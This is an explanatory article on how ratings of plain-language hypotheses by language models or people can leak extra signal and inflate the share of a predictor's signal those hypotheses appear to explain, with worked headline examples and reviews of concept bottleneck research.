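# Leakage when language models or human annotators rate hypotheses on a predictor's own inputs

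## What does it mean for hypotheses to explain a share of a predictor's signal?

Machine-learning models can often predict what people will do from text or images, sometimes better than researchers' written theories can, but their builders frequently cannot say what the models have picked up on. One way to find out is to write hypotheses in ordinary language, have a person or a language model judge whether each hypothesis fits each text, and measure how much of the model's predictive power those judgments reproduce. The result is reported as the percentage of the model's signal that the hypotheses "explain". This percentage depends on the quality of the judgments, and whoever makes them normally reads the same text that the model used. The judgments can therefore carry information that the hypothesis itself does not contain. This extra information is called leakage, and it can make a set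 of hypotheses look more complete than it is.

### The parts, in one example

Suppose a news site trains a model to predict which of its headlines readers will click. Each headline is an input, *x*. The outcome, *y*, is 1 if the headline drew more clicks than the site's median headline and 0 otherwise. The trained model is the predictor, *f*. For any headline, it returns *f(x)*, its estimate of the probability that *y* is 1, say 0.72.

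An editor looks through the headlines with high predictions and proposes the hypothesis *h*, "mentions being surprised". For each headline, *h* has a true value *t*, the answer a perfect rater would give using only the written definition (1 for yes, 0 for no). "Village stunned as river turns pink overnight" has *t* = 1, and "Council approves budget for new bus lanes" has *t* = 0. "What this dog dug up will change your weekend" is harder to rate because it is meant to surprise the reader but doesn't mention anyone being surprised. On a strict reading, it has *t* = 0.

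Nobody observes *t* directly. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, define the quantity to be measured as the result of whatever process the researcher would use with unlimited time and money. For text, that means experts applying a careful rubric that settles the edge cases. In practice, researchers instead use a rater *R*, a person or language model that receives *h* and *x* and returns a rating *r*. Ratings can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability or a point on a scale). Wherever *r* and *t* differ, a regression of clicks on ratings measures something other than the hypothesis as written.

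*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has a close real counterpart to this example. It uses headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate, and one hypothesis its method produced was that the headline refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared.

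### From data to named hypotheses

Procedures for finding such hypotheses differ considerably in their details. But in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a methods lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dell and Rambachan (2026) found that many share four stages: score, contrast, interpret and evaluate.

Scoring attaches a number to each input. The number can be the outcome, the prediction *f(x)*, or a position in an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together). Dell and Rambachan give two reasons for usually preferring the prediction to the raw outcome. Clicks are noisy, and *f(x)* is meant to keep only the variation that the headline can explain. The predictor can also score headlines that never ran.

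The second stage picks out examples that differ on the score. The news site could compare its highest- and lowest-scoring headlines, preferably within one topic, so that the comparison doesn't just show that celebrity news scores higher than local government news. With images, a researcher can also alter a single picture until its score changes. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this in 2024 with mug shots and a model of judges' detention decisions, and obtained pairs of similar faces with different predicted risks. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of anyone altering text to change a trained outcome predictor's score, so researchers working with text generally compare real documents.

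Someone then has to say what the difference is. Human subjects did this for the mug shots. Movva and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, ten texts where an internal feature was strongly active and ten where it was weakly active, and asked for one property that the first group had and the second lacked. GPT-4o gives answers such as "mentions being surprised."

The evaluation uses a held-out test set, which consists of inputs that the researcher set aside at the start and did not use to train the predictor or to find the hypotheses. This is necessary because a procedure that proposes enough hypotheses will always find some that happen to fit the data in hand. A researcher who tests many candidates on the held-out set still has to correct for their number. In one pipeline that Dell and Rambachan cite, that correction reduced 3,296 candidates to 13. Repeated inputs can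 also end up in both sets. Upworthy reused the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues had to make sure that no identical headline appeared in both.

The simplest check is to compare outcomes on the test set with and without the feature. If 58% of the site's headlines that mention surprise beat the median, against 48% of the rest, the difference is ten percentage points. Dell and Rambachan call this the validity of the hypothesis. They also argue that it does not matter how the hypotheses were produced if the search for them never used the test set, since each is then just another variable in the data.

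But a person or model has to fill in that variable by rating the inputs. Dell and Rambachan note on their own slide that the researcher still needs some way to measure the feature on the test set. That measurement is the rating *r*, and using a held-out split does not bring *r* closer to *t*. Some pipelines also use ratings earlier, to choose how a hypothesis is worded. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, rate 200 texts for each of three candidate wordings, kept the wording whose ratings best matched the internal feature, and then used the same model to rate the held-out texts.

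(A neighbouring problem has a confusingly similar name. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, write of "training leakage" when a language model's training data overlap with the researcher's sample. That can happen whatever the hypotheses say, and it is a separate matter from what a rating picks up from the text in front of the rater.)

### The completeness formula

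Validity concerns one hypothesis at a time. To judge a whole list, researchers compare how well the ratings predict with how well the predictor does:

$$\text{explained share} = \frac{\text{performance of hypotheses} - \text{naive}}{\text{performance of benchmark} - \text{naive}}$$

The hypotheses' performance is measured with a simple model, typically a regression, that receives only the ratings. The benchmark is a flexible predictor with access to the full input, and both are compared with a naive rule that ignores the input. The share explained is the simple model's improvement over the naive rule divided by the flexible predictor's improvement over the same rule. Economists call this ratio completeness, and it is also called coverage.

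Researchers usually measure performance on yes/no outcomes with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen clicked headline a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the Upworthy task, the 20 hypotheses of Movva and colleagues together reached an AUC of 0.693, and the one about surprise reached 0.56 by itself. For numerical outcomes, researchers tend to use R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for. The same team got an R² of 0.755 when they predicted the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews from 20 hypotheses, which means that the squared errors were about a quarter of what they would have been if the model had always guessed the average rating.

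Suppose the news site's naive rule has an AUC of 0.50, its predictor 0.70, and a regression on the ratings for five hypotheses 0.60. The hypotheses then explain (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50), or 50%, of the predictor's signal.

The formula comes from economics, where it was used for a slightly different purpose. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses it to measure how much room a theory leaves for a better one. Accuracy alone can't show this, because the best possible accuracy differs between problems. Predicting 55% of stock movements correctly is a striking success, but the same accuracy would be a disaster for the Earth's movements. The formula therefore divides the reduction in error that a theory achieves by the largest reduction possible with the same inputs.

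*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) tested how well existing theories predict the sequences people produce when asked to make up eight coin flips. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.250, and the theories achieved 0.249. The best attainable error was 0.243, from a lookup table that records how often people wrote each possible sequence. The theories' improvement over guessing was statistically significant, but it was only 0.001 of a possible 0.007, or about a seventh (the paper gives roughly 15%).

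A lookup table won't work for headlines because nearly every one is unique, so the trained predictor has to serve as the benchmark. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, a particular algorithm gives only a lower bound on what is achievable. If an ideal predictor of clicks would reach 0.75, the site's five hypotheses capture 40% of the predictable signal, but 50% of what this predictor found. The share can even exceed 100% if the regression on ratings beats a mediocre benchmark.

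The analyst also chooses the naive figure. In a reanalysis of survey answers about inflation, Dell and Rambachan started from ten structured variables about each respondent and counted only what the hypotheses added. Those variables alone gave an R² of 0.108. Suppose the news site did the same with topic and headline length, and these alone reached an AUC of 0.56. If adding the ratings raises that to 0.61, and the full predictor remains at 0.70, the share is (0.61 − 0.56) / (0.70 − 0.56), or 36%.

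### Predicting the outcome or predicting the predictor

So far, both the hypotheses and the benchmark have predicted *y*. Baron and colleagues (2026) used the formula this way on child protection case notes, with an AUC of 0.5 as the naive figure, and reported that five themes capture about 84% of the signal.

Other researchers use the predictor's own score as the target. They regress *f(x)* on the ratings and report the R². The formula still applies, but it reduces to the R² of the regression, because the benchmark reproduces its own score perfectly (an R² of 1) and the naive rule has an R² of 0. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug shot study, for example, their two new features and all previously known facial features together explain 27% of the variation in the predictor's score. When the target is *y*, an R² is not a completeness figure, because nobody knows the best R² that the inputs allow.

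The two versions can give different results on the same data. A predictor usually has quirks, such as a preference for headlines with numerals that is unrelated to real clicks. Hypotheses that fail to reproduce these quirks score lower when the target is *f(x)*, but not when it is *y*. AUC also depends only on how a model ranks the headlines, while R² depends on the distances between scores. The site's five hypotheses could easily recover half of the AUC gain but account for only 30% of the variance in *f(x)*. The 84% and 27% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

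### Why a language model usually does the rating

The theories that Fudenberg and colleagues tested needed no rater, because a computer could work out each theory's prediction from inputs like the prizes and probabilities in a lottery or the previous flips of a coin. A hypothesis like "mentions being surprised" needs a rater to judge whether it is true of each input. Rating 20 hypotheses on the 10,000 held-out Yelp reviews requires 200,000 judgments, which would take a person about 555 hours at ten seconds each.

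Language models took over this work because they turn text into variables, often "cheaply and at massive scale" (Dell and Rambachan, 2026, *Measurement in the Age of AI*). But some methods are still expensive. Movva and colleagues estimated that two rival methods, which also rate every training text while they search for hypotheses, would each cost more than $500 and take 78 hours on 200,000 reviews. Rating only a held-out set is much cheaper, and in some studies people still do it. For example, new human raters scored the held-out mug shots.

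To see whether a language model's ratings resemble a careful person's, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose the model and an editor agree on 90% of headlines, and each marks a feature as present in 20% of them. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69. For a rarer feature that each marks as present in only 10% of headlines, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

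A rater typically sees the text but not the outcome, as in the prompt that Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini. The prompt contains seven worked examples, the property and the text. The model must answer yes or no, with at most a sentence of explanation, and must answer no when uncertain. Its answer can therefore reflect the text's topic, its tone or anything else in it that might attract clicks. A rater who answers yes to the headline about the dog because it teases the reader in the way surprising stories do has recorded teasing as surprise. If teasing headlines also get more clicks, the rating now carries some of the predictor's signal that the hypothesis does not.

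## When does a rating leak, and how far can it inflate the explained share?

A rating leaks if it still helps to predict the outcome *y*, or the prediction *f(x)*, once the true value *t* is known. For example, a rater checking whether headlines mention being surprised will mistakenly mark "yes" for a few that don't. If those few get more clicks than the other headlines that don't mention being surprised, the rater's mistakes contain information about clicks, and a regression on the ratings will attribute that information to surprise.

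In symbols, a rating is free of leakage when

$$I(R; f(X) \mid T) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The bar means "given", so the condition is that the rating adds nothing about the prediction for someone who has the true value. When the target is the outcome, *Y* takes the place of *f(X)*. Mistakes that break the condition are differential errors, because their rate depends on the prediction or the outcome.

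The term "leakage" comes from research on concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first predict a set of named concepts from an input and then predict the outcome from those concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a stricter definition, which requires that a concept's representation contain no information about the input beyond the concept itself. By that standard, a rater who makes more mistakes on long headlines leaks even if length is unrelated to clicks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage as occurring when the representation is more informative about the outcome than the true concept is. This definition misses some cases that matter here, because a careless rater's ratings can leak and still predict the outcome less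 well than the true values would.

Three other things change the explained share and are easy to mistake for leakage. One is random error. A rater who misreads headlines at random adds noise to the ratings, which lowers the share.

The rated feature may also be truly correlated with other features of the input. For example, headlines that mention surprise may be shorter than average, and short headlines may get more clicks. A perfect rater's answers would then predict clicks partly through length. This is a good reason not to claim that surprise causes the clicks, but the ratings are correct and the explained share is not inflated.

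Another problem is label paraphrase, where the hypothesis restates the outcome. "Would make readers want to click" could be rated perfectly and explain nearly everything without teaching the editor anything. More careful rating can't fix that. Vague hypotheses such as "is intriguing" partly restate the outcome and also leave the rater plenty of room to rely on an overall impression.

With a list of hypotheses, the condition applies to all the ratings given all the true values. Suppose the rating for surprise also reflects whether the headline mentions an animal. If "mentions an animal" is on the list and rated accurately, the total explained share hardly changes, although some of the share due to animal mentions is attributed to surprise. If it isn't on the list, the total rises. Espinosa Zarlenga likewise separates leakage between concepts from leakage about the outcome.

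### How the extra signal gets in

A rating leaks most obviously when the rater can see the outcome, for instance when the click count is next to the headline in a spreadsheet. It can also leak when the rater knows which direction to expect. Telling the rater that surprising headlines tend to get more clicks reveals no outcomes, but it encourages the rater to label headlines surprising because they look clickable. A person who helped find the hypothesis by comparing high- and low-scoring headlines already knows the direction.

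Other cues in the input, such as exclamation marks or a celebrity's name, can also tip a borderline judgment. Psychologists know a version of this as the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours judgments of separate traits. (Whether language models do the same when they rate text is an empirical matter, and the next section takes it up.)

Such cues can affect soft ratings more easily than hard ones. A cue changes a hard rating only if it is strong enough to turn a no into a yes, but it can raise a probability from 0.05 to 0.15 on every teasing headline without anyone noticing.

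Researchers can also create a leak by putting many hypotheses into one prompt, which cuts the number of requests to a twentieth if each prompt holds 20. A language model writes its answers in sequence, and each answer can depend on the earlier ones. A "yes" to one hypothesis can therefore make a "yes" to the next more likely, and a single impression of the text can affect all 20 ratings.

Finally, Dell and Rambachan regard training leakage as a concern even when the search for hypotheses never used the test set. It is leakage in the sense used here if the model has memorised an outcome and this affects the rating, for example if it gives a higher rating to a headline that it has memorised as viral. Removing the outcome from the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the model can still draw on its training data.

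### How large the effect can be: a linear example

Let *t* be the true value of a hypothesis on a continuous scale, and let *u* stand for everything else the predictor uses. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are unrelated. The prediction is

$$f = a\,t + b\,u, \qquad a^2 = 0.25, \quad b^2 = 0.75$$

so *f* has variance 1, and a perfect rating of the hypothesis would explain a quarter of it. The actual rating is

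$$r = t + \lambda u + \varepsilon$$

where λ is the strength of the leak and ε is random error with variance σ², unrelated to *t* and *u*. The explained share is the R² from a regression of *f* on *r*, which is their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances. Because *t*, *u* and ε are unrelated, the covariance is *a* + λ*b* and the variance of *r* is 1 + λ² + σ². Hence

$$R^2 = \frac{(a + \lambda b)^2}{1 + \lambda^2 + \sigma^2}$$

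Some values:

| Rater | λ | σ² | Explained share | Correlation of rating with true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1 |
| Random error only | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.71 |
| Slight leak | 0.1 | 0 | 34% | 0.995 |
| Larger leak | 0.5 | 0 | 70% | 0.89 |
| Larger leak and random error | 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 0.67 |
| Leak in the opposite direction | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.89 |

The slight leak is the most worrying row. The rating's correlation with the true value is 0.995, which would usually be considered excellent, yet the share rises by more than a third. For small λ, the gain in the share is proportional to λ, while the loss of correlation grows only with λ². Checks of agreement are therefore insensitive to small leaks that substantially inflate the share. At the other extreme, a rating with λ of about 1.73 and no noise is a rescaled copy of *f*, so it appears to explain all of *f*.

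The last row shows that a leak can also hide a good hypothesis. A rater would cause this if they thought that clickbait never expresses genuine surprise and marked it "no" even when it plainly mentions someone being surprised.

Leakage and random error can also cancel each other out. With λ at 0.5 and σ² at about 2.2, the explained share is back at its correct value of 25%. A low share therefore doesn't prove that the ratings are free of leakage. In Dell and Rambachan's reanalysis of inflation survey answers, 20 internal features of a neural network recovered 77% of the predictive signal in the original researchers' hand-coding, and ratings of the 20 hypotheses named after those features recovered 51%. The naming and rating evidently lost some signal, but the real loss could have been more than 26 points, with leakage offsetting part of it.

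The example assumes one hypothesis, linear relationships and a very large sample. It also assumes that the leak picks up *u*, the exact mixture of other things that the predictor uses. A real rater is more likely to respond to a cue that is only related to *u*. If that cue has a correlation of 0.5 with *u* and none with *t*, a noiseless leak of strength 0.5 gives 41% instead of 70%. If *t* and *u* were correlated, the honest share would be higher (46% at a correlation of 0.3, with the same *a* and *b*), and none of that increase would be leakage. The algebra doesn't determine λ for an actual rater.

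### Yes/no ratings of hypotheses that explain nothing

Leakage can produce a large explained share even when the true share is zero. Suppose the news site's predictor labels 1,000 headlines, 500 as positive (likely to be clicked) and 500 as negative. The hypothesis is true of half the headlines in each group, so it is unrelated to the label.

The rater wrongly answers "yes" for 50 (20%) of the 250 positive headlines whose right answer is "no", and wrongly answers "no" for 50 of the 250 negative headlines whose right answer is "yes". The rater therefore says "yes" to 300 of the 500 positive headlines (60%) and 200 of the 500 negative ones (40%). Correct answers would give 50% in both groups, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the rater's mistakes.

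This rater is good by the usual standards. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 headlines, and since chance agreement is 50%, Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8. Neither accuracy nor kappa depends on which headlines the rater gets wrong, so a rater who got 10% of them wrong at random would have the same accuracy and kappa, but no gap.

One such rating has an AUC of only 0.60 for the predictor's call, but researchers usually have a list of hypotheses. With 20 unrelated hypotheses of this kind, a positive headline gets 12 yeses on average and a negative one gets 8. The difference between a random positive and a random negative headline has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the positive one has the higher count about 90% of the time (counting ties as half), which is an AUC of 0.90. The benchmark reproduces its own call perfectly, so its AUC is 1. The explained share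 is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 80%, even though the 20 hypotheses explain nothing.

Changing the target to actual clicks doesn't lower the explained share. If the call is right for 65% of clicked headlines and 65% of unclicked ones, its AUC for clicks is 0.65. The ratings, which are related to clicks only through the call, reach 0.62, so the share is again 80%.

The figure of 0.90 requires the true values to be unrelated to one another and the rater's mistakes to be independent once the call is known. Neither condition is realistic, because hypotheses on the same list often overlap, and a rater that misjudges a headline on one hypothesis will probably misjudge it on others. If the 20 hypotheses are equivalent to only five independent ones, the AUC falls to 0.73 and the share to 47%. The leaks don't all have to be in the same direction, though, since a regression can give a rating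 a negative weight.

Leakage falls slowly as raters improve. If the rater flips 5% of the answers in question instead of 20%, accuracy is 97.5% and kappa is 0.95 for every hypothesis. Twenty independent hypotheses still reach an AUC of 0.62, an explained share of about a quarter.

### Why a held-out test set does not help

Held-out data expose hypotheses that fit the training headlines by luck, but they don't expose leakage, because the rater responds to the same teasing tone and makes the same mistakes on the test headlines. In the examples above, λ and the 20% error rate are properties of the rater, so they are the same in any sample.

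Corrections for testing many hypotheses fail for the same reason. They set a stricter threshold to exclude results that chance could have produced, but a 20-point gap on 10,000 test headlines is about 20 standard errors wide. It passes any such threshold, and more data only make the false finding more precise.

Dell and Rambachan propose judging a whole procedure by how often it returns hypotheses when the inputs and outcomes are unrelated. This is a sensible requirement, but a leaky rater can meet it. If nothing in the headlines predicts clicks, then no cue the rater picks up from them can predict clicks either, and the ratings will correctly show no relationship. Leakage from the text is harmful only when the text contains signal, because we then attribute that signal to the wrong hypothesis. The check would catch only raters who get the outcome from somewhere else, such as the prompt or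 their training data.

Researchers often take forward the hypotheses that scored best on the test set, which can make the inflation worse. Dell and Rambachan point out that the winners' scores are biased upwards because they were selected partly by luck. Leakage also affects the selection, because of two equally good hypotheses, the one with the leakier ratings will usually score higher. Statistical corrections for selecting winners account for the luck but not the leakage.

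### The digit experiment

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give the clearest early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a concept bottleneck model to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data.

The true value of both concepts was now "no" for every remaining image. Half the images were odd, so a model that predicts from the true values can only guess, and gets 50% right. The researchers trained one network to output a probability for each concept, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from those two probabilities alone. The second network got 69% right. That is 38% of the way from guessing to a perfect predictor, so the explained share would be 38%, even though the concepts' true values cannot help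 predict the answer here.

Earlier work attributed leakage to training both parts together, which pushes the concept network to encode whatever helps with the final task. Here the concept network was trained without the odd/even labels, but its outputs still carried information about them because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like it. The outputs for the two concepts correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction along which the images vary, and position along that direction alone distinguishes odd from even with 86% accuracy.

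A second demonstration in the same paper is closer to an ordinary explained share, because its concepts do have some bearing on the outcome. In artificial data with three concepts, the true concepts predicted the outcome with 74.5% accuracy, against about 60% for always guessing the more common answer. The concept network picked the right concept in 87% of cases, yet a model that used its raw outputs predicted the outcome with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a model with access to the full input. By the completeness formula, the true concepts explain about 37% of the signal and the network's flawed measurements of them explain 91%. When the researchers squeezed the outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5% and the share to 75%, so the result depended on the output format as well as the concepts.

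Joint training made leakage worse. In another artificial task, the outcome depended on three concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two. The true values of those two concepts predict the outcome with an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs could also predict the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data. A general-purpose language model is not normally trained on the clicks before it rates headlines, but a researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose ratings best predict clicks is also fitting the ratings to the outcome.

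Mahinpei and colleagues note that a model's estimated probability of "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well, but this doesn't establish that increased tremors are related to Parkinson's in the data. The same caution applies to any completeness figure based on ratings. The size of the effect in a small network trained to spot one digit doesn't transfer to a language model, but a language model's soft ratings are also graded responses to the whole input.

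### Hard ratings help, up to a point

If graded scores leak information, rounding them to yes or no should stop the leak. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) reran the digit task with soft concept predictions and with hard (rounded) ones. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft predictions and 50.5%, which is chance, with hard ones. They conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely.

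That is true of the digit task, where no image came close to counting as one of the missing digits and rounding turned every score into a correct "no", but it isn't true in general. Rounding removes a leak only if the leak is too weak to change an answer. The yes/no example above used only hard ratings and still leaked. The leak also survives rounding in the linear example. If *t* and *u* are normally distributed and we split both the true value and the leaky rating (λ = 0.5, no noise) at the median to get yes/no answers, the perfect hard rating explains 16% of the variance in *f* and the leaky one 44%, compared with 25% and 70% before rounding. Both shares shrink by the same factor, so the leaky share is still 2.8 times the true one.

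Mahinpei and colleagues also doubt that hard labels fully solve the problem, but their evidence supports a different point. They drew random planes through the space of possible images and used the side on which each image fell as a meaningless "concept". With 100 such concepts, a model could tell odd from even 78% of the time using hard labels and 92% using soft predictions. The hard labels seem to be the images' true sides. If so, they contain no rating error and can't leak under the definition used here, so only the 14-point difference can be leakage. The 78% is still a reason to be wary of long lists. It gives 100 meaningless but correctly measured features an explained share of about 58%, with 50% as the naive figure and the 99% that a similar network achieved from the pixels as the benchmark.

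One reasonable objection to rounding is that many features come in degrees. "Scientists speechless after discovery" expresses more surprise than "Mayor mildly surprised by poll", and a rater who gives them 0.95 and 0.6 may be recording a real difference that a yes/no answer would lose. If stronger surprise gets more clicks, the soft ratings should predict clicks better than the rounded ones, and it would be wrong to call that improvement leakage.

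Whether a soft rating leaks depends on how the hypothesis defines the feature. If the feature is a yes or no, the strength of the surprise isn't part of the hypothesis, and an explained share based on soft ratings can include predictive power that comes from that strength. If the feature is how strongly the headline expresses surprise on a scale from 0 to 10, the true value is a number, and a rating that tracks it is accurate. The soft rating then leaks only if it helps predict clicks beyond what that number predicts. Researchers who want to count the effect of intensity should therefore include it in the hypothesis before anyone rates the inputs. They shouldn't assume that a rater's probabilities for a yes/no feature measure intensity.

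Ratings may instead measure doubt about whether a concept applies. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show that a concept predictor's uncertainty can be useful. It was impossible to tell whether the concept applied in any of the cases with one outcome, and it was clear in all the cases with the other. Hard (yes/no) concept predictions identified the outcome only 51.9% of the time. When the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its yes/no answers, accuracy rose to 95.2%. Asking a language model the same question many times and averaging the replies is a similar idea. On the digit task, accuracy with the network's averaged answers stayed at chance, so the researchers recommend this procedure as a way to keep the uncertainty without the leak.

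This is sensible for prediction, but in an explained share the average is leakage, because someone who knew the true concept for every case in that dataset would still learn a great deal about the outcome from the average. The outcome there is associated with ambiguity, which is a different hypothesis. If readers click on headlines that leave it unclear whether anyone was surprised, the editor should write that down and have it rated separately.

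### Is some leakage benign?

Most researchers who work on concept bottleneck models treat leakage as a defect. Almudévar and colleagues trace it to training, which rewards each component for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still meet its target. People who inspect the component then misread it, and people who change it to correct the concept unknowingly change other things too. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a training penalty on whatever part of the component the concept can't predict. A researcher who uses an off-the-shelf language model as a rater can't apply such a penalty.

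Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this attitude has gone too far. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts has to be less accurate than it could be. In one of his experiments, the task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs with 22 of the 112 available concepts, such as wing colour. A model with very little leakage got 47.6% right. Another model had 500 extra units that could carry any information at all, and it got 73.3% right while recognising the concepts about equally well. The two also used the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were the same in both models, about as many as in two training runs of the non-leaky model. (This took an extra training objective that penalises errors made after someone has corrected all the concepts. Without it, the overlap was 2.0.)

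He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the representation keeps all the information about the outcome that the concepts lack. Localisation means each concept's information stays in its own part of the representation, so a person can change one concept without disturbing the rest. He sees no reason to prefer a less accurate model whose explanations are just as incomplete.

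This argument is convincing for prediction but not for explained shares, which are meant to measure how much information the concepts miss. A news site that only wants to know which headline to run should use whatever ratings predict best, including leaky ones. But a sufficient representation makes up for everything the concepts lack, so its explained share will be close to 100% however poor the list of concepts is. With the leaky bird model as the benchmark and random guessing as the naive rule, the non-leaky model has an explained share of about 65%. The other 35% is a useful estimate of what the 22 concepts leave out, and it would disappear if the leak were counted as part of the explanation.

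In principle, the defence could still hold where the leak can be localised. The 500 extra units in the bird model are separate from the 22 concept units, so an analyst could leave them out and calculate the share from the concept units alone. A rater instead returns a single value, such as "yes" or 0.7, that already mixes the hypothesis with the leak, and separating them takes outside information such as reference labels.

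Even for prediction, the case for benign leakage has since weakened. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that his two conditions are not enough. Correcting a wrong concept can make the final prediction worse by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They also tested this on bird photographs, with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one by one. In models trained with the earlier paper's objective, the corrections had at some point made the predictions worse in 91.2% of the sequences. A further training objective reduced this to 51.4%, with accuracy at about 78% either way. They still consider benign leakage a worthwhile goal, but think it needs stricter conditions.

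Their result has a counterpart in the linear example. With λ at 0.5 and no noise, the regression of *f* on the leaky ratings gives them a weight of about 0.75, although the correct weight is 0.5. If someone then replaces the ratings with perfectly accurate ones but keeps the fitted weight, the explained share falls from 70% to 19%, which is lower than the 25% that the hypothesis can explain without leakage. Even if surprise does cause clicks, an editor who adds it to a headline will get only two-thirds of the improvement that the inflated weight predicts.

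## Do language models' ratings absorb signal beyond the hypothesis?

To find λ for a real language model, a researcher needs the model's ratings, the outcome, and reference labels accurate enough to stand in for the true values, all for the same texts. The researcher can then check whether the model's mistakes depend on the outcome. Most of the relevant studies were designed to answer other questions, and several show label paraphrase or unreliability rather than leakage.

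### Mistakes that depend on who is speaking

The clearest case of differential error comes from interviews. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Trained sociologists had built the scheme of 19 codes, one of which was low educational ambition. The best model reached an average F1 of only 0.41. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a rater finds with the share of its yeses that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

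In 10 of the 19 codes, the models' mistakes depended on the interviewee's characteristics. For low educational ambition, the errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, and 49% more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters. This bias was enough to reverse the sign of a relationship in the data. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' codes made biased errors on only one code, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the pattern.

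Suppose someone had trained a predictor to tell from an interview whether the speaker was a refugee, and then tried to explain the predictor with the models' ratings of educational ambition. The models' mistakes would have helped to identify refugees, and the share explained by ambition would have included that help, which is leakage as defined here. Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the models made these mistakes because they had seen little text from these populations, but did not establish which features of the text caused them. These models were also poor raters on a hard task, and a model that checks English headlines for mentions of surprise may do much better.

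Comparing a model with human raters won't necessarily reveal such mistakes, because people can make them too. Pita also describes an experiment in which Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The model's scores correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both the model and people treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. The raters were guessing an outcome, not applying a definition, so the experiment doesn't test for leakage, but it does show that a person and a model can agree because they misread the same cue.

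### Concepts that restate the label

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) studies a procedure much closer to the one that produces explained shares. It compares two ways of finding plain-language features that predict a label.

One was an existing method, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a language model proposes concepts after it is shown texts that the current classifier gets wrong. The same language model then rates every text for each concept, and a linear model predicts the label from the ratings.

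Wang and colleagues show a language model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels and ask it what distinguishes them. Two other models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, then rate the texts for the proposed feature without seeing each other's answers. Wang and colleagues discard the feature if the two models' agreement (kappa) is below 0.70. Otherwise, they keep it only if it improves predictions when added to the features already chosen.

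They ran both methods on ten classification tasks from seven text collections, with a balanced sample of 1,000 texts per task. The tasks included recognising news topics, sarcasm and deceptive reviews. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods were practically tied, averaging 0.707 for the Text Bottleneck Model and 0.708 for the screened features.

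The two lists of features were very different, though. The Text Bottleneck Model used the concept "mention of athlete or sports team" to recognise sports news, and this concept alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.972. The best predictor in the study reached 0.990, so by the completeness formula the concept explains 96% of the signal. The concept's ratings correlated at 0.94 with the label.

This is mainly label paraphrase, because the concept nearly restates the label and the ratings could all be correct. Some leakage may be mixed in. For example, a report on a footballer's tax trial mentions an athlete even if the newspaper files it under business. A rater who says it doesn't, because the story isn't really about sport, makes a mistake that improves the prediction. The accuracy figure doesn't show how much comes from such mistakes and how much from the concept's closeness to the label.

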